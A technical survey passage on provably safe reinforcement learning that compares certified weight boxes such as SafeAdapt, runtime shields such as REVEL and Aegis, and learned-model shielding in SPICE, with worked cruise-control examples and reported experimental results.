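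A policy with two weights shows why this helps. Let the lane-keeping policy compute $k = w_1 w_2$, as a very small two-layer network might, and start with both weights at 1. Suppose training is heading for $w_1 = 3$ and $w_2 = 0.5$, where $k$ is 1.5 and the car is safe. No certified box can contain both policies, because it would also contain $w_1 = 3$ and $w_2 = 1$, where $k$ is 3. But two boxes are enough:

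| Box | $w_1$ | $w_2$ | Largest $k$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around the first policy | 0.9 to 1.1 | 0.4 to 1.2 | 1.32 |
| Around the target | 0.9 to 3.1 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 1.86 |

The policy with $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = 0.5$ lies in both, so training can cross from one box to the other there.

Lechner and colleagues sketch a similar loop for neural networks but report no experiments with it. The agent gathers data with weights drawn from a certified box, the algorithm takes a gradient step and clips the mean weights to the box, and the verifier searches for a new box around the result. Each round would need a new search, which could be slow because a search can take up to 15 minutes for 16 neurons. The new box may also have a different invariant, so the software would have to switch boxes at a reset or check the current state before switching. But a failed search wouldn't have to stop learning, because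 the policy can keep changing inside the old box.

Even a long chain of boxes can't connect two safe policies separated by unsafe weights. For example, one weight might decide how a robot passes an obstacle, with −1 sending it left, 1 sending it right and 0 sending it straight into the obstacle. Any chain of boxes from −1 to 1 must include 0, so it can't be certified. The engineers would have to train the right-hand policy without letting the intermediate versions act, and then verify it separately.

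### SafeAdapt

*SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) presents the most developed version of this idea for reinforcement learning. Its method, SafeAdapt, is for an agent that has learned one task safely and must learn another without becoming unsafe on the first.

The engineers supply a function that labels an action unsafe if it has any chance of leading to an unsafe state in the next step. SafeAdapt uses this function to list all safety-critical states, which are those with at least one unsafe action, and the safe actions in each.

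The method then looks for the largest box around the original weights in which every network rates a safe action highest in each of these states. This condition is awkward to optimise because the top-rated action changes abruptly as the weights change, so the method uses a smoother score, the total probability that the network gives to the safe actions. If no state on the list has more than $M$ safe actions, a score above $M/(M+1)$ in every state is enough to ensure that the top-rated action is safe. With two safe actions, for example, a score above 2/3 means that at least one of them has a probability above 1/3, while the unsafe actions together have less than 1/3.

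If weight $i$ may move by $\alpha_i$ in either direction, the optimisation problem is

$$\max_{\alpha}\ \sum_i \log \alpha_i \quad\text{such that the lowest score in the box is above } \frac{M}{M+1}.$$

The sum of logarithms increases with the volume of the box. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) developed the algorithm for solving this kind of problem in *Provably Safe Model Updates*. It alternates between enlarging the box and adjusting a penalty for breaking the constraint, then checks the final box separately. Interval arithmetic gives the lower bound on the score and takes at most four times as much computation as running the network normally.

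Interval arithmetic works better here than in the lane example because SafeAdapt checks one state at a time. If $x$ is exactly 1 and only $k$ varies from 0.5 to 1.5, then $x - kx$ gives $[-0.5, 0.5]$ with no splitting.

Finally, the agent trains on the new task with PPO, and after each update the software clips every weight to its range:

$$\theta \leftarrow \text{clip}(\theta,\ \theta_0 - \alpha,\ \theta_0 + \alpha),$$

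where $\theta_0$ stands for the original weights. The paper's main theorem states that every network produced this way takes only safe actions on the original task, from any starting state. It assumes that there are finitely many states and actions, that every safety-critical state has a safe action, that the original network scores above the threshold, and that the agent always takes its top-rated action. The proof is short. The lowest score in the box is above the threshold, so every network in the box has a safe top-rated action in every state on the list, and clipping keeps all the updated networks in the box.

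The assumption that a safe action always exists can fail. A cruise-control car 2 metres behind the lead car and closing at 10 m/s has no safe action left if it decides once a second. Using SafeAdapt for cruise control would require labels that forbid every action that takes the car outside the invariant, not just those that cause an immediate crash, so somebody would still need to know the invariant.

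Anisimov and colleagues tested SafeAdapt in two small grid worlds. In Frozen Lake, the agent crosses a 4×4 grid of ice to reach a goal, and the holes move between the first task and the second. In Poisoned Apple, it collects good apples on a 5×5 grid and avoids poisoned ones, and the apples change places. Only the Frozen Lake agent is told which task it is doing.

They compared SafeAdapt with unrestricted PPO and with elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which penalises changes to weights that mattered for the first task but doesn't forbid them. The results are averages over ten training runs, measured after training on the second task:

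| Environment | Method | Critical states with a safe choice, task 1 | Safe episodes, task 1 | Reward, task 1 | Reward, task 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake | PPO | 88% | 10% | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Frozen Lake | EWC | 94% | 60% | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Frozen Lake | SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Poisoned Apple | PPO | 93% | 100% | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Poisoned Apple | EWC | 93% | 100% | 1.02 | 0.86 |
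| Poisoned Apple | SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 0.91 | 0.96 |

In Frozen Lake, unrestricted PPO still chose safely in 88% of the critical states, but its unsafe choices in the other 12% ruined nine episodes in ten. SafeAdapt prevented this and learned the second task just as well. In Poisoned Apple, no method ate a poisoned apple in the test episodes, so the certificate made a difference only in states that those episodes didn't reach. The certificate also didn't preserve the agent's skill at the first task, where the reward had been 1.96 before the update.

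On larger versions of Frozen Lake, SafeAdapt remained perfectly safe on the first task. On an 8×8 grid, PPO made a safe choice in only 49% of the critical states and EWC in 79%. But SafeAdapt's success rate on the second task fell to 88%, while both competitors always succeeded. (With one pass-or-fail test per run, 88% looks like seven successes out of eight, although the paper reports ten runs.)

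### What SafeAdapt does not make safe

SafeAdapt's guarantee covers the first task, but the agent gathers its new data on the second. If the holes have moved, an agent that avoids every old hole can still fall into the new ones while it learns. Anisimov and colleagues report how safe the updated agents are on the old lake, but not how often they fell into holes on the new one.

The guarantee also covers only top-rated actions, whereas PPO samples from all actions while it gathers data. Suppose the network gives the one safe action a probability of 26% and three unsafe actions slightly under 25% each. Its top-rated action is safe, but an agent that samples will act unsafely 74% of the time. SafeAdapt's score can allow this because a low enough temperature setting exaggerates small differences between actions, bringing the safe action's score close to 1.

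The certificate also does not cover the training that produced the original policy. In the experiments, that training was ordinary PPO for up to 500,000 steps on Frozen Lake and 20,000 on Poisoned Apple, followed by supervised training on the list of safe actions. A real-world agent would need to get a safe first policy another way, such as from a hand-built controller or supervised training alone.

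The theorem could cover data collection when the environment stays the same and only the reward changes, for example if the owners of a delivery robot want it to save more energy on the same routes. The first task's labels then remain correct. If the agent always took its top-rated action and explored by drawing its weights from the certified box, as Lechner and colleagues propose, the theorem would cover every policy that acted. This combination is untested, and varying the weights within a small box may not provide enough exploration.

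Listing the states is another obstacle. An 8×8 grid has only 64 squares, but cruise control has 30 million combinations if gaps up to 100 metres are listed in steps of a centimetre and closing speeds up to 30 m/s in steps of a centimetre per second. Even then, the proof would not cover the values between steps. To cover those, the verifier would have to use ranges for the state as well as the weights, which would bring back the loose bounds of the lane example.

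If the software has the labels available while the agent acts, it could also block the unsafe actions. Anisimov and colleagues object that such a filter can hide the fact that the network no longer behaves safely on its own. This is a good reason to prefer a certified network in a finished product that will run without a filter, but a weaker one during data collection, where the action that reaches the environment is the one that matters.

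### How large the box should be

A small box restricts what the agent can learn, while a large one may contain unsafe policies or be too difficult to verify. Depth makes this worse by shrinking the largest safe box. In the lane example with one weight, centred on 1, the weight can vary by 1 in either direction before $k$ exceeds 2. If $k$ is the product of two weights, each can vary by only 0.41, and with five weights by 0.15. These limits are exact, so a better verifier can't improve them. A batch of PPO updates can move a weight by up to about 0.1, so in the worst case training could reach the edge of the five-weight box in its second batch.

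For real networks, loose bounds shrink the box further. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues explain that uncertainty in the early layers passes through all the later ones, so the early layers tend to get the narrowest ranges. In a deep network, they may have almost no freedom to change. In one experiment, the researchers trained only the last layer of an 18-layer image classifier after the first task. That might suit an agent whose early layers already detect everything it needs, but not one that must learn to detect something new.

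The largest box isn't necessarily the most useful. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues saved boxes at different points in the optimisation and found that the best ones for learning a second task came early. Later boxes were larger, apparently because the algorithm had widened the ranges of weights that hardly affected the output, while the weights that had to change for the second task could barely move.

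The researchers got better results by deciding in advance which weights to leave free. In a test on handwritten digits, a network confined to the ordinary box reached 20% accuracy on its second task. When they used a small sample of data from that task to find the weights it needed, and froze the other 82.5%, accuracy rose to 73%. Without data from the second task, the best result was 39%. In reinforcement learning, the direction of recent updates might guide this choice, but SafeAdapt simply maximises the region's volume.

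A box of any shape may not contain a good policy. Anisimov and colleagues state that their theorem doesn't guarantee one for either task, and the lack of one may be why SafeAdapt sometimes failed on the 8×8 lake. An agent that has to stay safe on several tasks has even less room, because its weights must stay where all the boxes overlap, and each new task can shrink that overlap but never enlarge it.

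## Guarding every network with one verified backup controller

Certifying a box of weights requires a proof about neural networks, and that proof no longer applies once training moves the weights outside the box. A shield puts no condition on the weights. It checks each action just before it takes effect and substitutes a safe one if necessary, so the proof only has to cover the shield and a simple backup controller. Anderson and colleagues used a shield in 2020 because the verifiers of the time couldn't handle their networks.

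### Leaving the network out of the proof

Suppose the engineers have a backup controller $g$ and an inductive invariant $\phi$ for it, so that $g$ keeps the system in $\phi$ from every state in $\phi$, whatever the worst-case model allows. Let $f$ be any network. The shielded policy $h$ is

$$h(s) = \begin{cases} f(s) & \text{if } P^\#(s, f(s)) \subseteq \phi \\ g(s) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

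If every possible next state after $f(s)$ lies in $\phi$, the system does $f(s)$. Otherwise it does $g(s)$. A short induction shows that it never leaves $\phi$:

1. The system starts in $\phi$, because $\phi$ contains every starting state.
2. Suppose it is in $\phi$ at step $t$. If the network's action passes the check, every possible next state is in $\phi$, since that is what the check tests. If the action fails, $g$ acts, and $g$ keeps the system in $\phi$.
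3. The system is therefore in $\phi$ at every step, and $\phi$ contains no unsafe state.

The argument does not depend on any property of $f$. The network may be untrained, badly trained or adversarial, and it may be a different network at every step. The argument therefore still holds under most of the complications of data collection, such as exploration noise, stale copies of the network and weights that change halfway through a drive, because these only affect which action the shield checks. The one condition is that the shield checks the exact action the system will carry out.

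The simple cruise-control policy described earlier, which holds its speed when that is safe and otherwise brakes fully, is already a shielded policy whose network always outputs "hold speed". A real network could output any action between holding speed and full braking. Suppose the gap is 12 metres, the closing speed is 10 m/s, full braking is 5 m/s², and the software decides once a second. If the network outputs braking at 4 m/s², the car will be 4 metres from the lead car after one second and closing at 6 m/s. It would then need 3.6 metres to stop under full braking, so the shield allows the action. If the network outputs 3 m/s², the car will have 3.5 metres left but need 4.9 metres to stop, so the shield brakes at 5 m/s² instead. The gentlest braking the shield would allow here is about 3.8 m/s².

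The check has to cover the whole second, not only the end. If the gap is 0.45 metres and the closing speed is 2 m/s, a car braking at 4 m/s² would hit the lead car partway through the second, even though the calculated gap at the end is again 0.45 metres.

Each check takes a little arithmetic per step, whereas a proof about one network takes half an hour or more. The engineers can update the weights as often as they like without a new proof. If they change the backup controller, the new $g$ needs a proof with its own $\phi$. As with any change of invariant, the software may switch only if the current state lies in the new $\phi$.

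### Shields fixed before training

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) compute a shield before learning begins. They write the safety requirement in temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "once the valve opens, it stays open for three seconds", and supply a coarse, finite-state model of the environment. An algorithm then turns the requirement and the model into a game between the environment and the system. The environment chooses what happens next, the system chooses an action, and the system loses if it ever reaches an unsafe state. The states from which the system can always avoid losing, whatever the environment does, serve as $\phi$.

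One of their examples is a water tank that holds 100 litres. Up to 1 litre a second flows out, between 1 and 2 litres a second flow in while the valve is open, and the valve has to keep each setting for at least three seconds. The game has 602 states, and computing the shield took less than a second. The shield forbids opening the valve above an automatically computed limit of 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres.

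Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield blocks an action only if some environment that fits the model could then cause a violation, so no shield based on the same model could be more permissive and still be safe. In their four test domains, shielded agents broke no safety rules and learned at least as well as unshielded ones, often faster. But Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) point out in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a survey and benchmark of such methods, that the approach suits only small, discrete state spaces, because the computation needed for the initial construction grows exponentially with the number of states.

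*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (Fulton and Platzer, 2018) starts from a proof about continuous motion instead. Fulton and Platzer use a theorem prover to show that a controller is safe even though it allows several actions, and a second tool turns the proof into a formula that the software can evaluate while the agent runs. The learner may choose any action that satisfies the formula. If measurements contradict the model, the proof no longer applies, and the algorithm lets the agent try any action.

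They tested this on cruise control, where the policy could brake, accelerate or hold the relative speed. After 100,000 training steps, they ran the learned policies from 12,848 starting states. The shielded learner's policy never crashed, while the policy from ordinary learning crashed from 82% of the starts. The shield may also have improved the driving somewhat, since the shielded policy followed the lead car properly from 473 starts, compared with 72 for the ordinary policy. But it still drove poorly, losing track of the lead car from 96% of the starts.

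Both methods need an explicit description of $\phi$. An alternative is to check, before each action, whether the backup controller could still rescue the system afterwards. *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022) uses this approach for a pendulum that has to stay roughly upright. The software simulates the network's action for one step and then the backup controller for up to 100 more. If the pendulum tips too far at any point in the simulation, the backup controller takes over at once. This is easy to set up, but 100 steps are only five seconds here, and the result holds for longer only if the simulation ends in a state from which the backup controller is known to be safe. In an uncertain environment, the software would have to follow the whole reachable set instead of a single simulated path.

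### Shields built after training

It is easier to design a good backup controller once there is a good policy to copy. Zhu, Magill and colleagues (2019), in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, take a trained network and search for a simple program that behaves like it and has a safety proof. For a pendulum that starts within 20 degrees of upright and must stay within 90, the search found the rule

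$$a = -12.05\,\eta - 5.87\,\omega,$$

where $\eta$ is the angle and $\omega$ the angular velocity. A solver then looks for an invariant, in the form of a polynomial that is positive on every unsafe state and never rises above zero on the states the program can reach. If it finds none, the search for a program continues. The program becomes $g$, the invariant becomes $\phi$, and together they guard the network. In simulation the shield never had to interrupt the pendulum network, and across the systems they tested it typically slowed the controller by no more than a few percent.

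Shi, He and colleagues (2024), in *Synthesizing Efficient and Permissive Programmatic Runtime Shields for Neural Policies*, have since made such shields lighter. Their method, Aegis, replaces the high-degree polynomial with a simpler test. For a quadcopter, the shield computes the command

$$\kappa = -0.48\,\eta - 1.29\,\omega$$

and uses it whenever the network's own command differs from it by more than 0.59. Compared with the shields of Zhu and colleagues, those from Aegis ran 2.2 times as fast, used 3.9 times less memory and intervened 1.5 times less often. They corrected every unsafe command in the experiments.

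This test measures the distance to a safe action and doesn't predict the next state, so the induction above doesn't apply to it directly. It would need a separate proof that every command within 0.59 of $\kappa$ keeps the quadcopter inside an invariant. Aegis also chooses the threshold for a trained network, and the commands of a network early in training would exceed it far more often.

The larger problem is that both methods need a trained network to copy, so they offer no protection while that network is learning. They are still useful for an agent that trains in a simulator and keeps learning after delivery, because a shield with a proper invariant protects any network, including every later version of the one it was built from.

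### Improving the shield during training

A shield fixed before training protects the whole run, but its designers don't yet know how a good policy will behave. REVEL, the algorithm of Anderson and colleagues, begins with a shield like that and replaces it as the agent learns. The engineers supply the first backup controller and its invariant by hand. The algorithm then goes through three steps, over and over:

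1. **Lift.** It trains a neural network to imitate the backup controller $g$. The shielded policy now consists of this network, $g$ and $\phi$, and at first it behaves much as $g$ would alone.
2. **Update.** A standard learning algorithm improves the network with data that the shielded policy gathers. Since $g$ and $\phi$ don't change, every version of the shielded policy is safe.
3. **Project.** It searches for a new backup controller that imitates the improved policy as closely as possible and that the verifier can prove safe. The proof supplies the new $\phi$.

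The verifier checks only the backup controllers, never a neural network. These controllers are piecewise linear, a form suited to verification. They divide the state space into regions with flat boundaries and apply a different weighted sum of the state variables in each. For example, a controller for cruise control might have one rule for long gaps to the car ahead and another for short ones.

In the projection step, the algorithm picks a region, cuts it in two and fits a new linear rule on each side. It fits these rules using the moving boxes of certified weights described in the previous section. It keeps the cut if the result is a better imitation. More regions allow a closer imitation but take longer to verify.

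Only part of the network's progress carries over to the next round, which begins with a network trained to copy the new backup controller. That network has to relearn anything that a piecewise linear rule can't express. At the end, REVEL returns the last shielded network, which keeps what it learned in the final round.

### What interventions cost the learner

When the shield overrides the network, the system's action doesn't depend on the network, so that step gives no information about how to change the network's weights. REVEL computes the gradient, the direction in which to adjust the weights, as though such steps contributed zero.

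The resulting error is easy to bound. The true gradient is an average over all steps, and REVEL's version sets the contribution of some of them to zero. If no single contribution is larger than $M$, and the shield steps in with probability at most $\zeta$, the two averages differ by at most $M\zeta$. (The proof that Anderson and colleagues print takes a longer route and drops a constant on the way, but under their assumptions this direct argument gives the same dependence on $\zeta$.)

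Their main theorem carries this error through $T$ rounds of learning:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} J(g_i)\Big] - J(g^*) = O\Big(\sigma\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{T}+\epsilon} + \beta + L_J\,\zeta\Big).$$

The left side is the regret, which is how much the average cost of the backup controllers exceeds the cost of the best one, $g^*$. On the right, $\sigma$ measures the noise in the gradient estimates, $\epsilon$ measures the error in the projection step, $\beta$ measures the bias from sampling, and $L_J$ measures how quickly the gradient can change from one policy to the next.

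Only $1/T$ shrinks as training continues. If the shield keeps intervening on a fifth of all steps, the $\zeta$ term stays the same however many rounds the agent trains. More training therefore can't be relied on to close the gap left by a shield that intervenes constantly, though one that rarely intervenes barely hurts the agent's performance.

The theorem is more useful for explaining results than for predicting them. It assumes that the cost is a convex function of the policy, which is true of few control problems, and it compares backup controllers with the best backup controller rather than the best network.

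One variant of the system in *Learning When to Act* (2026) had a very high $\zeta$. The full system learns both what command to send and how long to wait before sending the next, but this variant used a fixed wait and learned only the commands. In a pendulum task, the shield stepped in on 80.6% of steps, and the resulting controller was little more than a conventional linear one.

### How well REVEL worked

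Anderson and colleagues compared REVEL with DDPG, CPO and a version of REVEL that kept its first shield throughout. REVEL matched or beat DDPG on seven of the ten tasks and did much better on one of them, car racing. It beat CPO on four tasks and was slightly worse on two. REVEL's safety therefore did not reduce its performance much. DDPG and CPO both had safety violations during training on eight of the ten tasks.

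Updating the shield helped on four of the ten tasks, and the difference was large on two, noisy road and mountain car. When a robot had to get round an obstacle, the path of the agent with the fixed shield bent visibly where the shield took over, while REVEL's path was smooth. In cruise control, REVEL's agent closed the gap faster and braked later than the agent with the fixed shield, and still didn't crash.

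Replacing the shield took up most of the computing time:

| Task | Network updates (s) | Shield updates (s) | Share spent on the shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 1,097 | 56 | 4.9% |
| Pendulum | 1,292 | 113 | 8.0% |
| Mountain car | 1,900 | 5,315 | 73.7% |
| Car racing | 4,361 | 15,892 | 78.5% |
| Noisy road, 2D | 935 | 25,514 | 96.5% |
| Obstacle | 4,332 | 27,818 | 86.5% |

Each run computed five new shields at even intervals. Each shield took about 85 minutes on the two-dimensional noisy road and 11 seconds in cruise control, because the safety requirement in cruise control is much simpler. Even on the noisy road, the whole run took a little over seven hours, while verifying every network would have taken years.

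On the other six tasks, the version with the fixed shield did about as well or better, without any shield updates. It makes sense to try a fixed shield first and update it only if it keeps overriding the agent.

The proofs in these experiments covered only a fixed number of steps. This is enough if they cover a whole episode, which lasted 100 or 200 steps, but not for a car that drives all day.

### When the shield is too cautious

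A shield allows an action only if its backup controller can keep the system safe afterwards. Suppose engineers give a car a backup controller that brakes gently, at 2 m/s². At a closing speed of 10 m/s, it needs 25 metres to stop, so the shield keeps the car at least that far from the obstacle, even though the car could stop in 10 metres by braking harder. The agent can't discover that the shield is too cautious, because the shield prevents it from driving closer at that speed.

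Over-approximation makes the problem worse because the shield blocks some safe actions when the calculated set of next states is larger than the true one. REVEL reduces the problem by searching for better backup controllers, but can't eliminate it because each new controller must be piecewise linear and provably safe. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) is a later paper on shields that adapt.

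A large $\phi$ is hard to compute. Krasowski and colleagues report that Hamilton-Jacobi reachability analysis, one of the most general methods, becomes infeasible with more than four state variables. Other methods can handle more variables but fewer shapes of safe set. Their benchmark used a six-variable model of a drone, and they say that converting $\phi$ into a form the shield can check quickly would take too much computation for larger systems. A shield therefore suits systems whose safety depends on a few variables, such as a gap and a speed, even if the network uses many others.

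### Replacing, projecting or masking an action

The rule at the start of this section hands control to $g$ whenever the network's action fails. There are other ways to correct an action, and the choice affects how well the agent learns. Take the car that is 12 metres behind and closing at 10 m/s, where any braking between about 3.8 and 5 m/s² is safe, and suppose that the network asks for 3:

- **Replacement** ignores the request. The shield brakes at 5 m/s², as the backup controller would, or picks a random value from the safe range.
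- **Projection** uses the safe action closest to the request, which is 3.8 m/s².
- **Masking** restricts the network beforehand, so that it can only choose from the safe range.

All of these methods are safe if the shield is given the safe range. Krasowski and colleagues compared them on a pendulum and on the drone, using five combinations of learning algorithm and action type, with ten runs of each. As the theory predicts, no shielded agent violated the safety requirement, while unshielded agents still violated it after training had converged. On the drone task, replacement with a random safe action gave the highest average reward and needed the fewest interventions.

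This is a little surprising, because projection changes the network's action least. One likely reason is that projection moves every unsafe action to the edge of the safe range, so the agent gathers a lot of data about the edge and little about the interior, while random replacement spreads the data evenly. Masking avoids this distortion, but Krasowski and colleagues' version for continuous actions requires the safe range to have the same centre as the full range. Close behind another car, only hard braking is safe, so the safe range is off-centre and their method wouldn't work.

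Hamilton and colleagues also got better results from switching to a backup controller than from projection. They trained 880 agents on the pendulum and on docking a spacecraft in two and three dimensions. Agents trained with projection had their first successes earlier, but those with a backup controller reached higher rewards with less data. They attribute this to the backup controller intervening only at the last moment, which leaves the agent free to explore until then.

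Malaniya and colleagues describe a more elaborate correction, Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding, in which a planner searches for an action that is safe and also makes progress on the task. This should waste fewer steps than full braking, but it requires planning while the system runs.

### What the agent should learn from a correction

Suppose the network commands full acceleration at 12 metres and the shield brakes instead. The car stays safe and collects a high reward for following closely. If the training data pair this reward with the network's command, the algorithm treats accelerating at 12 metres as a good action.

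One fix is to record the action the system actually took. This makes the data accurate, but leaves no evidence in them against the bad request. It also causes problems for on-policy algorithms such as PPO, which require every action to come from the current policy. In Hamilton and colleagues' experiments, this stopped PPO from improving in almost every case. On one version of the two-dimensional docking task, PPO's success rate was zero. On the pendulum task, the agents kept the pendulum upright with the shield on, but with the shield off it fell after an average of 65 of the 200 steps.

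A better fix is to keep the network's proposed action in the data and subtract a small penalty from the reward whenever the shield intervenes. Krasowski and colleagues found that this gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions for both replacement and projection. These agents even did better than the average unshielded agent.

The penalty can almost completely change how the agent behaves. In one set of docking experiments with PPO, the shield intervened on 69% of steps when there was no penalty, and on about one step in 700 when each intervention reduced the reward by 0.001. In REVEL's theorem, this corresponds to reducing $\zeta$ from a value large enough to be a serious obstacle to almost zero.

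Hamilton and colleagues describe another idea that they didn't test. When the shield blocks an action, the software can use its model to estimate what would have happened and add that imaginary step to the training data. The cruise-control agent could then learn from crashes that never happened. At present this works only with off-policy algorithms, and the imaginary steps are only as accurate as the model.

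### Taking the shield off

The guarantee covers the shielded system, not the network alone. This doesn't matter during training, but afterwards the engineers have to deploy the shield with the network or find another proof of safety. Alshiekh and colleagues say that the shield has to stay on. Without a penalty for requesting unsafe actions, the best policy may include such requests, since the shield will replace them with safe actions. Even with a penalty, the agent isn't guaranteed to have stopped making them.

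Hamilton and colleagues measured how much this matters by testing their agents with the shield on and with it off. The table gives the results for PPO with a shield that simulates the backup controller:

| Task | Penalty for interventions | Success, shield on | Success, shield off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | No | 100% | 100% |
| Pendulum | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Docking, 2D | No | 92% | 34% |
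| Docking, 2D | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| Docking, 3D | No | 50% | 44% |
| Docking, 3D | Yes | 89% | 92% |

On the pendulum, no agent needed the shield. In two-dimensional docking, many depended on it heavily, and the penalty reduced the dependence without removing it. Agents trained in the same way from different random starting points also differed in how much they depended on the shield, so a developer can't tell in advance whether a particular agent will become dependent. Hamilton and colleagues didn't vary the size of the penalty, and a larger one might have worked better.

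Success rates can also hide an agent's dependence on its shield. Unpenalised agents trained with an explicit-invariant shield docked about as often with it off (83%) as with it on (85%). But with it off, they broke its speed limits on 155 of an average 230 steps, while penalised agents broke them about once per attempt. Tests of unshielded agents should therefore count violations as well as successes, and should be run in a simulator.

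Agents trained with a penalty for violations but no shield were consistently among the best when tested without a shield, so shielding does not generally help learning, at least on these tasks. The shield's purpose is to prevent the violations that those agents learned from. Where such violations are unacceptable, Hamilton and colleagues recommend training with both a shield and a penalty.

Depending on a shield can be useful. In *Learning When to Act*, the agent tries to wait as long as possible between commands to save communication. When the researchers trained it without the shield and its penalty, the average interval at the best checkpoint fell from 0.385 to 0.266 seconds on the pendulum, from 0.308 to 0.167 on CartPole and from 0.281 to 0.222 on a drone. The experiment removed the shield and the penalty together, so it can't separate their effects, but the researchers think the shield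 lets the policy wait longer by guiding the agent during training and providing a safety floor in use. An agent like this should rely on its shield, as long as nobody later removes the shield to save computing time.

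## Where the model of the environment comes from

A shield protects any network, but its proof holds only if the worst-case model allows for everything the real environment can do. Every other closed-loop proof depends on the same assumption. Let $\text{supp}\,P(\cdot \mid s,a)$ be the set of next states that can really follow action $a$ in state $s$. The worst-case model must then satisfy

$$\text{supp}\,P(\cdot \mid s,a) \subseteq P^\#(s,a) \quad\text{for every } s \text{ and } a.$$

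If the model's sets are larger than necessary, the guarantee still holds, but the shield blocks some safe actions. If they are too small, the guarantee fails. Suppose the engineers assume that the car can brake at 5 m/s², but a wet road allows only 4 m/s². At a closing speed of 10 m/s, the car now needs 12.5 metres to stop, but the shield lets it get as close as 10 metres before braking.

Anderson and colleagues wrote REVEL's model of each task by hand, from the task's physics. To keep verification feasible, they used only linear pieces, replacing functions such as the sine with linear upper and lower bounds and allowing any value in between. For angles from 0 to 0.5 radians, for example, $\sin x$ lies between $0.95x$ and $x$. This works well for a simulated pendulum, whose equations are well known. For a real car, somebody has to set limits on tyre grip, brake wear and the behaviour of the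 driver in front. Anderson and colleagues warn that a user who describes the environment badly may believe a system is safe when it isn't.

### Safe data needs a model, and a learned model needs data

When nobody can write down a model of the environment, the agent can learn one from data, but it needs a model to decide which actions are safe while collecting that data. For example, to learn how a car behaves when it brakes late, the agent has to brake late without knowing beforehand whether the car will stop in time.

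No algorithm can get out of this circle without assumptions. *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) points out that a system that can change abruptly may respond very differently to a slight change of policy. For example, braking tests on a dry road reveal nothing about a patch of ice beside it. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) likewise says that nobody can certify any policy as safe without some assumption about the unknown dynamics.

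An algorithm can therefore either start with some prior knowledge or leave part of the run unprotected. SPICE, which Anderson and colleagues published in 2022, leaves the beginning unprotected.

### How SPICE works

SPICE learns a model that predicts one step ahead, and uses it both to train the policy and to shield it:

1. A random policy acts for ten episodes with no shield.
2. The algorithm fits a model to all the data gathered so far.
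3. The network trains on 70 simulated episodes inside this model, where crashes do no harm.
4. The new policy acts for ten real episodes behind a shield that uses the model. The algorithm then returns to step 2.

The shield looks a few steps ahead. It first replaces the learned model with a linear approximation near the current state $x$ and the proposed action $u$:

$$x' = Ax + Bu + c + \Delta,$$

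where each entry of the unknown error $\Delta$ lies between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$. It then works backwards from the safety requirement to find the weakest precondition, which is the least restrictive condition on a program's inputs that guarantees a given condition on its output. For a program that computes $x + 1$, the weakest precondition for a positive output is $x > -1$. In SPICE, the "program" is the environment model and the result is a condition on the next few actions. Finally, the shield searches for a sequence of actions that meets this condition and whose first action is as close as possible to the proposed one. It carries out only that first action and repeats the whole calculation at the next step.

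Anderson and colleagues give the example of a car with a speed limit of 1. Its speed changes according to

$$v' = v + 0.1a + \varepsilon, \qquad -0.01 \le \varepsilon \le 0.01.$$

The car is travelling at 0.9, and the shield looks two steps ahead. In the worst case, the speed is $0.91 + 0.1a_0$ after one step and $0.92 + 0.1a_0 + 0.1a_1$ after two. Both must be at most 1, so

$$a_0 \le 0.9 \quad\text{and}\quad a_0 + a_1 \le 0.8.$$

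Suppose the network proposes $a_0 = 1$. The shield changes this to 0.8, the closest value that leaves a safe choice for $a_1$. This assumes that the car can't brake, so $a_1$ is at least 0. A car that can brake could safely use $a_0 = 0.9$ and follow it with $a_1 = -0.1$.

Obstacles make the calculation harder because the safe region is no longer a single convex shape. A robot near a box is safe to the left of it, to the right, above or below. A five-step plan could be in any of these four regions at each step, which gives $4^5 = 1{,}024$ combinations. SPICE avoids this by requiring the whole plan to stay in one region, which leaves only four cases to check. This excludes some safe plans, but the robot can still move from one region to another where they overlap.

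### How accurate the model has to be

Let $\delta_M$ be the largest probability, over all states and actions, that the real next state is more than $\varepsilon$ from the model's prediction. Anderson and colleagues prove that the state after $i$ steps is safe with probability at least

$$(1-\delta_M)^i$$

for any $i$ up to the horizon, the number of steps the shield looks ahead. The reason is simple. If the model is accurate at every step, the shield's calculation is right, and each step is accurate with probability at least $1-\delta_M$.

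For a risk of at most 1% over five steps, we need $(1-\delta_M)^5 \ge 0.99$, which gives

$$\delta_M \le 1 - 0.99^{1/5} \approx 0.002.$$

The model may therefore make a large error in at most one step in 500. (The paper also prints a formula for $\delta_M$ that would allow large errors in 98% of steps, which must be a mistake.)

If a model makes no large error in $n$ independent test steps, we can be 95% confident that its error rate on such steps is below about $3/n$, so 1,500 steps without a large error would be enough to show this level of accuracy on such steps. But the theorem requires this accuracy in every state, and the test steps come only from states that earlier policies visited. A new policy may visit other states, where the model is likely to be less accurate.

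Five steps is also a very short time. To keep the risk at 1% over a million steps, $\delta_M$ would have to be about one in a hundred million, as small as the $\delta$ calculated earlier. Testing that would take about 300 times as many steps as the run itself.

The theorem also assumes that the shield can always find a safe sequence of actions. With a short horizon, this often fails. At ten decisions a second, five steps last half a second. If a car is 8 metres behind the lead car and closing at 10 m/s, full braking at 5 m/s² leaves a gap of 3.6 metres after half a second, so the shield finds no violation. But the car needs 10 metres to stop, so it will crash. By the time the crash comes within the horizon, no safe sequence exists, and SPICE falls back on a simple controller that can't always prevent it. An inductive invariant would have excluded this state from the start.

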